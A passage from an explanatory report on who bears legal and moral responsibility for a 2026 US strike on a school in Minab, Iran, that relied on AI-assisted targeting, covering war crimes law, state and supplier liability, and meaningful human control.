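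The trusting analyst could be guilty of dereliction if unit rules required analysts to look at the video. The analyst who knew the error rate could be guilty of wilful dereliction. The commander could be guilty of neglecting the duty to verify targets, particularly if written procedures required a 20-minute check and the commander's timetable made it impossible. An analyst who skipped the check because of that timetable would have a good defence, since a person who cannot perform a duty is not derelict in it.

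Precise procedures make this offence easier to prove. An analyst can dispute what "exercise appropriate care" required, but not what "open the latest image and record its date" required. An army could therefore improve accountability by writing down the checks it expects and giving people time to carry them out. But it could also require checks that nobody has time to complete, then prosecute junior soldiers for skipping them.

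Dereliction applies only to people subject to military law, so a court-martial could not normally try a civilian intelligence official, a Palantir engineer or the defence secretary for it. Its penalties are also much lighter than those for murder, and a conviction for neglecting a duty does not adequately reflect the deaths of schoolchildren.

American military law has few better options for prosecuting a targeting mistake. Kumar reports that the Uniform Code doesn't list specific war crimes, and that prosecutors ordinarily charge service members with general offences. The law professors Geoffrey Corn and Rachel VanLandingham criticise this because a soldier who kills a prisoner faces the same murder charge as one who kills a spouse at home. Brian Cox, a retired military lawyer who generally doubts that mistaken strikes are unlawful, thinks murder and involuntary manslaughter charges fit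 targeting decisions poorly.

A separate federal statute, the War Crimes Act, covers both soldiers and civilians. According to Just Security, it criminalises acts such as murder and intentionally causing great bodily harm, but excludes collateral damage and lawful attacks. An analyst who never suspected that the target was civilian would be hard to prosecute under it.

### The UN mission's finding on Minab

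On September 17, 2026, the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran concluded that the strike on the school was a war crime. The Human Rights Council had created the mission in 2022 to investigate Iran's crackdown on protesters. Its three members are Sara Hossain of Bangladesh, Viviana Krsticevic of Argentina and Max du Plessis of South Africa, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). The mission's investigators interviewed 73 people and examined satellite images, videos and weapon fragments. The United States did not answer their requests for information.

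The mission found that the school building was the intended point of impact and that the US had not adequately verified what it was. As quoted by Anzalone (2026) in *UN Report*, the mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence". The mission concluded that the US "acted wilfully, that is with the requisite mental element of recklessness", and that there were reasonable grounds to believe it had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission based the crime on customary law because the Rome Statute has no equivalent.

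"Reasonable grounds to believe" is roughly the standard ICC judges apply for an arrest warrant, and it is much lower than the proof beyond reasonable doubt they need for a conviction. The mission also wrote about what the United States did, but criminal courts try individuals for war crimes, not states.

Two legal commentators soon criticised the mission's reasoning. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejects its case for a war crime, though the author does not defend the campaign and has no doubt that the United States, Israel and Iran all committed war crimes during the conflict. Rona (2026) is more sympathetic in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, but thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

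The best-supported finding is that the school building was the intended target. The mission counted seven detonation points across the school and the naval base, including direct hits on the centre of the school. This fits the preliminary American finding that the building was still on the target list. If a missile aimed at the base had strayed, anyone's failure to check the school would matter far less.

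There is also good evidence that the United States did not do everything feasible to verify the target. The school was easy to recognise from above, and Just Security points out that Iran's defences did not prevent the United States from getting new images. In April, more than 100 experts on international law in the United States, including Harold Koh and Michael Schmitt, said that the strike probably violated the law of war and could also be a war crime if those responsible had been reckless.

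*Yes, the Minab school case investigation is "complex"* (2026), a commentary published on a Duke University site, makes two points that do little to excuse the failure. It compares the strike with the more than 13,660 targets that American forces hit, but attackers must take precautions for each target, however many others they attack correctly. It also describes the school as being on an active missile base, but a wall had separated the school from the base for about a decade.

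The finding of recklessness is much weaker, because a serious failure to check can result from ignorance as well as from conscious risk-taking. Amnesty International (2026) had distinguished the two in March, treating a failure to identify the school as gross negligence and reserving recklessness for attackers who knew about the school and went ahead without adequate precautions. That standard for recklessness is too narrow if it requires knowledge of the school, since an officer can be reckless by knowingly attacking a building that might well be civilian. But recklessness does require that someone was aware of that risk.

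It is also unclear whose awareness the mission meant. An analyst recorded the changes to the site in 2019, the officers who prepared the target apparently didn't know about them, and senior commanders reportedly knew that intelligence on Iranian targets was out of date. Even if the state had all this information in its files, a criminal court can't combine what different people knew to find that one of them had a guilty mind. After NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, a committee advising the Yugoslavia tribunal's prosecutor declined to blame the aircrew, who had been given the wrong target, or senior leaders, who had received wrong information from another agency.

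The commanders who reportedly bypassed the warnings about old data are the most plausible candidates for a charge of recklessness. It would be enough that they knew some of the fixed targets were likely to have become civilian and attacked without checking just to save time, even if they didn't know that this building was a school. CNN's unnamed sources support that account, but a court would need to see the warnings, establish who dismissed them, and hear the commanders' reasons. Without that evidence, the mission's conclusion is a good reason for a criminal investigation but doesn't establish anyone's guilt.

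Evidence about the interval between the missiles could change this assessment. According to YAC News, the mission found that a second munition struck the upper floor of the school, where children had moved after the first strike. If an officer saw children after the first impact and could have stopped the second missile, intent or recklessness would be far easier to prove. If the missiles were already on their way with fixed instructions, the interval is little evidence of what anyone was thinking.

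The mission's choice of crime is also a problem, because the Americans fired precision weapons at a particular building that they had labelled as military, which is not what lawyers usually mean by an indiscriminate attack. An attack on an unverified building is arguably not directed at a specific military objective, since the attackers don't know whether it is one. But the charge of recklessly making civilians the object of attack fits the facts more naturally, though it would face the same difficulty over the mental element.

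A legal analysis published in two parts in November separates the legality of the U.S. strike on an elementary school in Minab from accountability for it. *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (Amann and Dannenbaum, 2026) examines whether the available evidence establishes a violation of the law of war. *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (Just Security, 2026) examines American accountability. The separation is useful because the case for a violation remains strong even if no prosecutor can prove that an individual was reckless.

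### Who could hold a trial?

The ICC can normally try only crimes committed by citizens of its member states or on their territory, and neither the United States nor Iran is a member. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction without joining, but that would expose its own officials to investigation. Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) reports that the UN mission's report also found that Iran's crackdown on protesters involved crimes against humanity. The UN Security Council could refer the case to the court, but the United States can veto a referral. Even if the court gained jurisdiction, prosecutors would still have to satisfy Article 30.

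Other countries could try to prosecute. The Protocol requires its members to search for people accused of grave breaches, whatever their nationality, and many countries' laws allow trials for war crimes committed abroad. But most courts would need the accused to be in the country, and American officers can avoid travelling to countries where they might be arrested. Their lawyers could also claim immunity for official acts, and states disagree about whether that immunity covers war crimes. Iran could hold a trial because the deaths happened there, but it has neither the suspects nor the classified records.

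That leaves American courts, especially courts-martial. A general from outside Central Command leads the Pentagon's inquiry, so it has some independence from the people involved. But it is an administrative inquiry under Army Regulation 15-6, meant to find facts and make recommendations. An unnamed official told NPR that it would determine "how this mistake happened". Investigators who start by assuming a mistake may not ask whether a commander knowingly took an unjustified risk.

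Earlier cases give little reason to expect a prosecution. Kumar writes that US inquiries into strikes from Belgrade in 1999 to Baghuz, Syria, in 2019 focused on the rules of engagement and did not investigate the strikes as possible war crimes. After the 2015 attack on the hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, the US military found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict. It imposed minor disciplinary measures and said the term "war crimes" was "typically reserved for intentional acts".

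## What do the state and its suppliers answer for?

The United States is responsible for any breach of the law of war at Minab, even if no prosecutor charges anyone, because international law treats what soldiers do in their official role as the conduct of the state. The Hague Convention of 1907, which the United States has joined, makes a warring party responsible for "all acts committed by persons forming part of its armed forces". That includes acts against orders, so a government is still responsible if an analyst skipped a required check.

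The UN's International Law Commission, a body of legal experts, said in 2001 that a state is responsible for conduct that is attributable to it and breaches one of its obligations. Intent matters only if the obligation requires it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between states, held in 2007 that a state can be responsible for genocide even if no court has convicted an individual of it.

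The decisions to deploy the system and to bomb what it labelled are the state's conduct, although the label itself is nobody's conduct. If a supplier's engineers ran the system on the army's instructions, their work could count as the state's conduct too.

An honest mistake made after every feasible check may not be a breach. But state responsibility can reach further than criminal law when, as at Minab, several people each held part of the information. A criminal court would have to find one person who knew enough, while a court judging the United States could ask whether its armed forces did everything feasible to verify the target. Comparing two databases run by the same agency was surely feasible at some point in the seven years after an analyst noted that the site had changed. The government could reply that the duty falls on the people who planned the attack, who didn't know about the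 note, but the government itself had stored the note where they wouldn't see it.

A court can hold a state liable for an attack without convicting a pilot or a commander. In 2007, Dutch aircraft bombed a walled compound near Chora, in Afghanistan, and killed civilians. In 2022, a district court in The Hague found the Netherlands liable because the state had not adequately explained what information made the compound a military target.

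### What does a responsible state owe?

A state that has broken its obligations must stop the breach, guarantee that it won't happen again if the circumstances require it, and make full reparation. Reparation can mean restoring what the victims lost, paying compensation, or giving "satisfaction", such as an acknowledgement or an apology. In the lorry case, the army could replace the lorry, pay the driver's family for his lost earnings and admit that he was a civilian. Reminding analysts to be careful would not be enough to prevent a repetition, so the army would have to correct the model or stop relying on it.

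Months after the strike, the families in Minab were still waiting for an acknowledgement. By June, the United States had said only that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the neighbouring base, according to Airwars (2026). A compensation scheme could start from an existing list of victims. The partisan outlet Crust News reports in *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) that the Minab prosecutor's final count is 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Airwars reached almost the same minimum by reconstructing family trees to match children with their siblings and parents.

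No court is likely to order the United States to pay. The ICJ can hear a case only if both states have consented to its jurisdiction. Iran sued there after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States paid the families $61.8 million without accepting legal liability. The families received $300,000 for each wage-earning victim and $150,000 for each of the others. The United States has since withdrawn from a 1955 treaty with Iran that gave the ICJ jurisdiction over some of their disputes.

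Individual families have even fewer options. Foreign courts generally grant a state immunity for what its armed forces do in war, and American law bars most claims that arise from combat. Congress has let the Pentagon spend up to $3 million a year on condolence payments, which it makes without admitting fault. But the recipients must be friendly to the United States, and in some years the Pentagon has spent almost none of the money.

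Victims' compensation therefore depends heavily on how much their own government can demand. After the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, it paid China $28 million for the building and $4.5 million for the dead and injured.

### When must a state investigate a strike?

Working out what a state owes requires knowing what happened. Under Rule 158 of the ICRC's study of customary law, states must investigate war crimes allegedly committed by their armed forces and, if appropriate, prosecute the suspects. The Geneva Conventions also oblige states to suppress lesser violations, which is hard to do without looking for them.

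A lawful attack can kill civilians, so a report of civilian deaths doesn't always call for a criminal investigation. In 2019 the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, a research institute, published guidelines that recommend one when there are reasonable grounds to suspect a war crime. An administrative inquiry can deal with other possible violations, but should pass the case to prosecutors if it finds signs of a crime. The Pentagon's directive on the law of war requires staff to report possible violations when they have credible information. A destroyed school and an authenticated video of an American type of missile striking beside it easily meet that standard.

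Investigators need to be independent of the people they are investigating and to work quickly enough to preserve the evidence. Speed is especially important with AI, because an updated model may give a different answer from the one officers saw. On March 6, a week after the Minab strike, the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, by September 2. There is no public evidence that Claude handled the school's file. If it did, investigators would need logs or a preserved copy of the system to establish what it produced.

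After establishing what each reviewer saw, investigators could give the same file to officers who don't know the outcome and count how many notice the problem. If most miss it too, punishing the original reviewer would do little to protect other schools.

An inquiry that stops at the person who clicked "approve" can also miss the decisions that made the error likely, such as how many targets to choose, whether to order vetting, and whether the system was ready for use. Investigators should find out what the supplier had disclosed about the system's weaknesses and whether anyone passed that information on. They should also search for other targets with the same defect. If a ten-year-old entry led to a missile hitting a school, they should find out how many of the 13,000 or more other targets had entries as old.

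### What has happened to the official Minab inquiry?

On March 10, a White House spokesperson said the Pentagon would publish a full report on the strike, according to Amnesty International USA. CNN reported, in an article carried by Egypt Independent, that members of Congress say the general leading the independent review submitted a first version in April and that Central Command then held on to it. In May, Admiral Cooper said the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026).

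After that, the official statements became harder to reconcile. According to the NBC News report *Pentagon investigation into Iran school strike being finalized*, a person familiar with the inquiry said in June that Central Command had completed it, and the Pentagon was considering whether to classify the result. On June 24 President Trump said of the strike, "I don't think it was us." In July a Pentagon official called the investigation "ongoing". Crust News, citing Bloomberg, says Hegseth's advisers told staff in October that the report had been almost finished for months and would stay unpublished until at least after the November 3 midterm elections. It seems not to have been released by early December.

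Admiral Cooper attributed the delay to the complexity of the case. That explanation was reasonable in March, but it was much weaker after April, when a draft already existed. The Jerusalem Post reported that a former defence official told the BBC the case seemed "unusually opaque" and that such incidents are rarely complex enough to prevent earlier disclosure.

The inquiry's independence is also doubtful. The general came from outside Central Command, but Central Command controlled the draft, and its own officers had approved the strike. The Defense Intelligence Agency might have provided a second view. CNN reports that the agency had analysed earlier strikes on Iran's nuclear sites without an express request, and that Hegseth and the White House were upset when its findings undermined Trump's account. The agency's director later lost his job. After that, its staff had good reason to wait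 for orders. The agency would not have been a neutral judge of Minab either, because it ran the database that contained the false entry.

Congress has tried to force the release of the report. The Senate's draft defence bill would restrict three-quarters of Hegseth's travel budget to obtain details of the bombing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senators Seek to Pressure Hegseth on Iran Girls’ School Strike* (2026). But Senate Democrats blocked that bill in July in protest at the war, Lee reported in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (2026). This delayed one of the few measures that could have pressured Hegseth. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212.

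More than two dozen senators asked on July 13 for an unclassified account within a week and a plan naming specific corrective actions, as Stewart and Ali reported in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). Eleven days later, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) sent Hegseth seven questions to answer by August 14. He asked what formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and how the department reviews a target once someone has raised a doubt. His letter doesn't mention AI, but these may be the most useful questions anyone in Congress has asked about the strike, because software can't act on an analyst's doubt that never reaches the target file.

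### Can the law of war give the public a quick verdict?

Charlie Trumbull (2026) argues in *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* that this body of law isn't suited to giving people the legal clarity they want immediately after an attack kills civilians. His argument is well supported, since a photograph of a ruined school doesn't show what the attackers knew or could have checked. Early statements can also wrongly clear the attacker, as when Trump blamed Iran a week after the strike.

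But the attacker holds most of the evidence needed for a legal judgment, and waiting helps only if the attacker eventually releases it. The AP's reconstruction, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), attributes an "accountability vacuum" to both the Pentagon's silence and Iran's politicisation of the attack. UN investigators asked to visit the site but did not get permission. When they published their findings without American evidence, the State Department said it did not consider the report credible. A government can't fairly dismiss outsiders for lacking facts that it keeps secret.

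Trumbull's point justifies waiting some months for a legal conclusion, but not withholding everything until then. The Pentagon could have confirmed within weeks that its missile hit the school and that its records wrongly listed the building as military, since its preliminary inquiry had found both by March 11. Some details of how the United States collects intelligence may need protection, but an enemy would learn very little from the age of a database entry. Courts can also discourage secrecy by counting a state's silence against it, as the Dutch judges did.

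### What remains of the US civilian-harm programme?

US and Israeli air strikes on Iran killed at least 2,362 civilians between February 28 and April 7, according to official figures cited by Amnesty International USA. The Minab victims are about 7% of them. Senators are unlikely to write letters about most of the others, so those victims' families depend on the military having staff who routinely receive and investigate reports of harm.

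The Pentagon began building such a system in 2022 under Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary. His plan called for specialists in the regional commands, better records of civilian harm, and a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to collect lessons and advise commanders. Congress wrote the centre into law that December. Hegseth later cut the staff and, as Turse reported, the Pentagon scrapped a records database. In September 2026 Representative Thomas Massie filed a resolution to impeach Hegseth, noting that the strike on the school came after Hegseth moved to repeal civilian-protection requirements.

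Central Command has reportedly tightened its targeting procedures, which may prevent some mistaken strikes and so restores part of what the programme did. But tighter procedures don't replace the people who would investigate the strikes that still go wrong. The corrective plan the senators requested would be an obvious place to commit to rehiring them, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon will restore any of the lost posts.

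### When is a supplier liable?

The law of war binds states and armed groups, and individuals can commit war crimes, but a software company has no general duty to make its products comply with that law. Sari and Evans (2026) stress this point about British industry in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*. A supplier's obligations come mainly from its contracts, product liability law, and the criminal law on helping others to commit crimes.

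An army can require by contract a maximum error rate, warnings about known weaknesses, or a date beside every record, but usually only the army can enforce those terms. If the supplier of the lorry classifier broke its promise to report weaknesses, the army could claim a refund, but the driver's family would usually have no claim under the contract because they did not sign it. Palantir has denied responsibility for the data behind the Minab strike, but that does not settle what the Pentagon should have made it promise.

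**Product liability.** Manufacturers can normally be sued for injuries that their defective products cause. American military suppliers have a special defence, which the Supreme Court set out in 1988 in *Boyle v. United Technologies*. The supplier must show that the government approved reasonably precise specifications, that the product met them, and that the supplier warned the government of dangers known to the supplier but not to the government. The lorry's supplier would fail the last test, because it knew that its model confused pipes with rockets and told nobody.

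The driver's family would probably still lose. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the companies that built the Vincennes's combat system, and a federal appeals court dismissed the case in 1992. The judges reasoned that the government owes no duty of care to the people its forces attack in combat, and that allowing lawsuits against the manufacturers would indirectly create such a duty. The extent of the manufacturers' protection is contested, particularly where a contractor has ignored the military's instructions.

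This leaves a supplier with little legal reason to worry about foreign civilians. New EU product liability rules make it easier to sue over software by treating it as a product from December 9, 2026. But a family bombed outside Europe would first have to persuade a European court that those rules applied to an act of war abroad.

**Aiding and abetting.** Company executives can be guilty of helping to commit a war crime. In 1946 a British military court convicted Bruno Tesch and his deputy of supplying Zyklon B gas to Auschwitz knowing that the SS was using it to kill people. International tribunals have generally required that the accused gave practical help, that it had a substantial effect on the crime, and that they knew they were assisting it. The Rome Statute is stricter because it requires help given "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and few software executives would have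 that purpose. The ICC also tries only people, not companies.

As with command responsibility, a prosecutor would also have to prove that someone else committed a war crime. That may be impossible if every reviewer honestly trusted the label, even if the supplier knew the label was unreliable. The case would be much stronger if an army were knowingly attacking civilians and the company kept tuning its software for that purpose after its managers had received credible reports of the attacks.

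### Who decides what the software may be used for?

Suppliers can also restrict in advance how their products are used. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was over such restrictions. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to replace its bans on autonomous warfare and mass surveillance with a term allowing "all lawful uses", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Anthropic refused, and on March 3 Hegseth made the supply-chain designation.

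The case for the Pentagon's position is that elected governments and legislatures should decide how a country fights. Otherwise, an unelected company would have a veto over lawful operations, and commanders could not be sure that a tool they relied on would remain available. The case for Anthropic's position is that a model's maker may know better than its customer what the model can't do reliably. "Lawful" is also a weak limit where the law is unsettled and the government interprets it largely by itself, often in secret.

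On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk by two votes to one. It found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that continued use of Claude posed a national-security risk covered by the procurement law. In August a federal judge in San Francisco had found a separate designation of the company unlawful. Anthropic said it disagreed with the appeals court and was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). These rulings concern the government's powers as a buyer and don't settle who ought to set limits on military AI.

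Neither of Anthropic's two limits would have prevented the strike on the school, because people approved it. To reduce such errors, a supplier would need terms about decision support, such as requiring users to check a recent picture before relying on a nomination. It would have trouble checking compliance, since it can't normally see classified operations. An army can also turn to a competitor with fewer conditions. Legislators are better placed to set limits, because their rules apply to every supplier and they can demand evidence. Until they set those limits, a company's terms may be the only outside restriction on some uses, and civilians can't enforce them.

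### What do armies ask suppliers to build?

An army that buys software can require features that no court would impose on the supplier. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026), Lugo and Davis examined whether American procurement rules help officials do this. They invented two programmes, one buying an AI system and the other conventional software, and followed both through the planning phase of the Pentagon's main route for buying software. At each point where officials had to write a document or make a decision, Lugo and Davis checked whether the rules gave explicit, partial or no guidance on the problems peculiar to AI.

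The rules covered cybersecurity and step-by-step delivery consistently. They had weak or no provisions for governing training data, tracing a model's history, deciding when to retrain it, or noticing when its performance declines. They covered human oversight only partly, because the controls were scattered across supplementary documents and did not appear in the main instructions that buyers work from. Each office therefore has to interpret the controls for itself. One might require the supplier to show an image's date on the screen, and another might not think to.

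The study tested documents, not actual purchases, and its collection of rules dates from November 2025, before the 2026 changes. Its finding still matters because the Pentagon's portfolio for AI and autonomy was $13.4 billion in the 2026 financial year. Lugo and Davis recommend creating a dedicated route for AI within the existing process and changing the standard planning documents, so that buyers would consider human oversight while the design could still be changed.

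British guidance has a different gap, in its treatment of law. In the relevant part of Joint Service Publication 936, the Ministry of Defence's instructions on AI, Sari and Evans count almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on law. Its passages on assurance, the process of showing that a system is fit for use, don't mention legal requirements. Yet the ministry may deploy only systems that it can use lawfully. If a company spends years developing a targeting tool and the lawyers object at the end, the ministry has to pay for an expensive redesign or risk breaking the law.

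Sari and Evans urge the ministry to separate legal demands from ethical ones, work out exactly what the law requires of each kind of system, and tell companies those requirements early. They distinguish software that determines facts, such as "this is a lorry", from software that makes legal determinations, such as "this lorry is a military objective". People remain bound by the law in both cases, but they need different information to check each answer. If the ministry told a supplier only that users must "understand" its system, the supplier could reasonably provide a training video. If the ministry specified that an analyst must be able to verify the lorry before an attack, the supplier would know to provide the original image, its date and the model's record of confusing pipes with rockets.

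## Who is morally responsible when people and machines share a decision?

A supplier can make errors easier to catch by showing analysts the original image, and a state can repair some of the harm by paying compensation. But the family of the man driving the lorry may also want to know who wronged him. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame for his death and who owes his family an explanation, whether or not a court can hear the case.

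Suppose three people handled the nomination of the lorry. The analyst looked at one blurred still and confirmed the label "launcher". The reviewer saw the label and the analyst's confirmation, but no picture, and passed the file on. The commander read "launcher, confirmed twice" and ordered the strike. The commander had seen tests in which one in five of the system's nominations was false, but had still removed the pictures from reviewers' files a month earlier to save time. The analyst and the reviewer had never seen those results, and only the supplier knew that the model confused pipes with rockets. All three believed that the lorry was a launcher.

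### The argument for a responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. His argument is about machines that go on learning after they leave the factory:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control over what happened.
2. A machine that keeps learning while it works can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could predict or prevent.
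3. Some of the harm it does is therefore harm for which neither of them is responsible.

One of his examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor during an important meeting. The manufacturer can fairly reply that the lift had changed its own settings since it was installed. Ordinary machines don't raise this difficulty, because the maker transfers control to the user through the operating manual. The user is then responsible for what the machine does, unless it fails to behave as the manual describes, in which case the maker is responsible.

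Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, made a similar argument about war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender:

1. An army can fight justly only if someone can rightly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for choices that a truly autonomous weapon makes for itself, and neither is a commander who could not control those choices.
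3. The weapon is not responsible either, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
4. Using such weapons is therefore wrong.

Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make real choices but aren't fully responsible for them, and whom their commanders don't fully control. His first premise, about respect, is that an army treats people "like vermin" if it kills them without anyone being answerable, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He accepts that every war includes accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objects to weapons that typically kill without anyone being to blame.

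### Does a person's approval close the gap?

Sparrow thought human approval of every attack would avoid the problem for a while, although he expected the pace of battle to eventually force people out of the decision. He also saw a version of the problem even when a person makes the final decision. He described fighter aircraft in which software turns radar data into icons marking friends and enemies, and asked whether we could still hold the pilot responsible if an icon was wrong.

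Matthias had less faith in human checks. He wrote that if every machine could have its own expert supervisor, nobody would need the machine. This isn't true of armies, which have experts and buy software partly to help them work faster. He also objected that people can't supervise a machine that has better information than they do or works too quickly for them to follow, and this objection is more relevant to targeting.

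Neither argument applies directly to the lorry. The model that labelled it has no aims of its own, and three people could have stopped the strike. An army can also test such a model and learn how often it is wrong. A commander who knows that one nomination in five is false knows roughly what risk an unchecked approval involves, and people are responsible for the risks they knowingly take. Matthias therefore seems mistaken to dismiss such statistics because they guarantee nothing about a particular case.

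Whether a particular officer is responsible therefore depends on what the officer knew and could control. A system can reduce that knowledge and control without changing the officer's power to approve decisions.

**Knowledge.** A screen can omit the picture or show a label without any sign of doubt. It can also make one piece of evidence look like two. Suppose 200 of 1,000 nominations are false, and the commander assumes that the analyst and then the reviewer each catch half of the false ones they see and never reject a real launcher. The commander then expects 50 false nominations among the 850 marked "confirmed twice", or about 6%. But the reviewer has no picture and catches none. Even if the analyst does as well as the commander assumes, 100 of the 900 nominations marked "confirmed twice" are false, or about 11%.

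An officer has control only if they could realistically choose another option. A reviewer with five seconds per file has little control, as does one whose superiors punish refusals or send every refused file to someone more compliant. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso and colleagues, 2024) credits the British campaign group Article 36 with popularising the phrase "meaningful human control" from 2013. It quotes an early account of the idea, according to which someone who presses a "fire" button on a computer's cue "without cognitive clarity or awareness" isn't really in control.

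The reviewer of the lorry was free to refuse files but couldn't tell which ones to refuse. The analyst had some evidence and could have asked for more. The commander didn't know about the pipe but knew the general risk, and had the most control over how the others worked.

### When is it unfair to blame the reviewer?

After the strike, investigators would find the reviewer's name in the file beside the word "confirmed". *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) bases the idea in its title on well-known accidents involving automated systems and the press coverage of them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation by letting the blame fall on the nearest human operator. An Observer column, also titled *Moral crumple zones*, lists the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the pilots of a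 crashed Air France airliner among the people in this position.

An institution has an interest in blaming an operator, but the public may do so without encouragement. In TU Delft's *Ensuring that humans don't become a machine's moral crumple zone* (2023), the engineer David Abbink describes simulation studies of automated driving in which people said the driver was responsible even when they knew this was unreasonable.

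The person in the crumple zone may be partly to blame. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and prosecutors later charged the safety driver, who had been in a position to intervene. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think it is too simple to blame only the driver. They assign some of the moral blame to Uber, which chose to test its technology on public roads before it was safe, and to the Arizona authorities, which allowed the tests in order to attract technology companies. Even if the driver was careless, that does not excuse Uber and the authorities for making her carelessness so dangerous.

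It would be unfair to blame the reviewer for missing the pipe, because the file contained no picture of it. But after a month of confirming files without pictures, a thoughtful person would realise that these confirmations added nothing and that the commander might be relying on them. If the reviewer could safely have said so, staying silent was a fault. If complaining would have ended the reviewer's career, the fault was smaller, and more of the blame belongs to whoever made it so risky to complain.

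The analyst did have a picture, but confirmed something it didn't clearly show. The analyst deserves some blame for that if they had time to ask for the video, but much less if they had 200 more files to clear by noon.

### An experiment on felt responsibility

People may behave differently if they don't feel that a decision is theirs. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how restricting people's choices affects this feeling. They recruited 274 participants online, and each watched ten 40-second videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each video the drone ran into trouble, such as bad weather, and six possible actions appeared. An AI system greyed out the actions it classed as unsafe, leaving each participant with six, four, two or one, depending on their group. Participants had seven seconds to choose an action or reject them all.

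The AI was simulated and never removed the correct action. But in the tenth video every action led to a crash, so that every participant experienced at least one failure. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate their own responsibility, the AI's and its developer's.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible than those in every other group. They also felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker connection between their actions and the crash. Having two, four or six actions made no significant difference to how responsible people felt. Ratings of the developer's responsibility didn't differ significantly between groups. Faas and colleagues conclude that ratings of the AI's responsibility didn't change either, although one of their tests found a difference between the one-action and six-action groups. People without a choice therefore didn't clearly hold the AI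 or the developer more responsible.

The single-action group also saved the drone significantly more often in the first nine rounds than the other groups, which didn't differ significantly from one another. So the only restriction that made the drone safer also made its overseers feel less responsible. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight at all when the safest design leaves the person with nothing meaningful to do. They also warn that designers might add pseudo-choices that keep people feeling responsible without giving them real influence.

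In their study, participants could do nothing to prevent the last crash, yet those with several actions to choose from felt more responsible than those with only one. This suggests that an army could make its reviewers feel responsible, and so look conscientious, by adding a few useless options to the screen. A reviewer's report of feeling responsible for a strike is therefore weak evidence that the reviewer had real control.

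The conflict between safety and responsibility may also be less severe in targeting. In the experiment, rejecting every action couldn't save the drone, and participants did so in fewer than 2% of their decisions. But refusing a strike usually spares the people in danger from it, so a reviewer with the evidence to decide has a real choice between approving and refusing. Safety and responsibility also conflict only when the machine is more reliable than the person checking it, and the experiment's AI was always right until the last round. If the lorry model made the decisions alone, a fifth of its strikes would hit the wrong target. Showing the reviewer a picture would prevent some of those deaths and make it fairer to hold the reviewer responsible for the rest.

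### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, try to prevent responsibility gaps by design. They set two conditions for meaningful human control, which apply to the whole system of people, software and procedures. The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. The tracing condition requires that an outcome can always be traced back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system.

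*Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) explains tracking with a thermometer. The mercury moves when the temperature changes and stays still when only the humidity does, so it tracks temperature. A targeting process should likewise give different results for a lorry carrying pipe and a lorry carrying rockets. One mistake doesn't prove that the process fails to track this difference, because even a good thermometer can occasionally give a wrong reading. But a process that regularly approved strikes on lorries carrying pipe in a farming district would fail the tracking condition. The model doesn't have to make the distinction by itself, because an analyst with a clear picture and enough time could make up for its weakness.

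Tracing, as Santoni de Sio and Mecacci explain it, requires at least one person who understands what the system can and can't do, and who also recognises and can fulfil their own moral role in what it does. Naming someone on a form is not enough. If these qualities are split between people, everyone may have an excuse. The analyst and the reviewer understood that it is wrong to kill farmers, but didn't know how often the model made mistakes. The supplier's engineers knew the model's weakness but didn't take part in the decision. The commander comes closest to satisfying the condition, having seen the error rate and understood what was at stake.

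A weakness of the tracing condition is that a manager at the supplier might satisfy it too. The manager could have known about the pipes and understood exactly how the army would use the model, yet been unable to stop this strike. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add a useful requirement, that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. The manager then answers for hiding the flaw, and the commander for ordering strikes without pictures. Tracking and tracing were meant for designing systems, and they are more useful for showing that an army should not have used a system than for dividing the blame afterwards.

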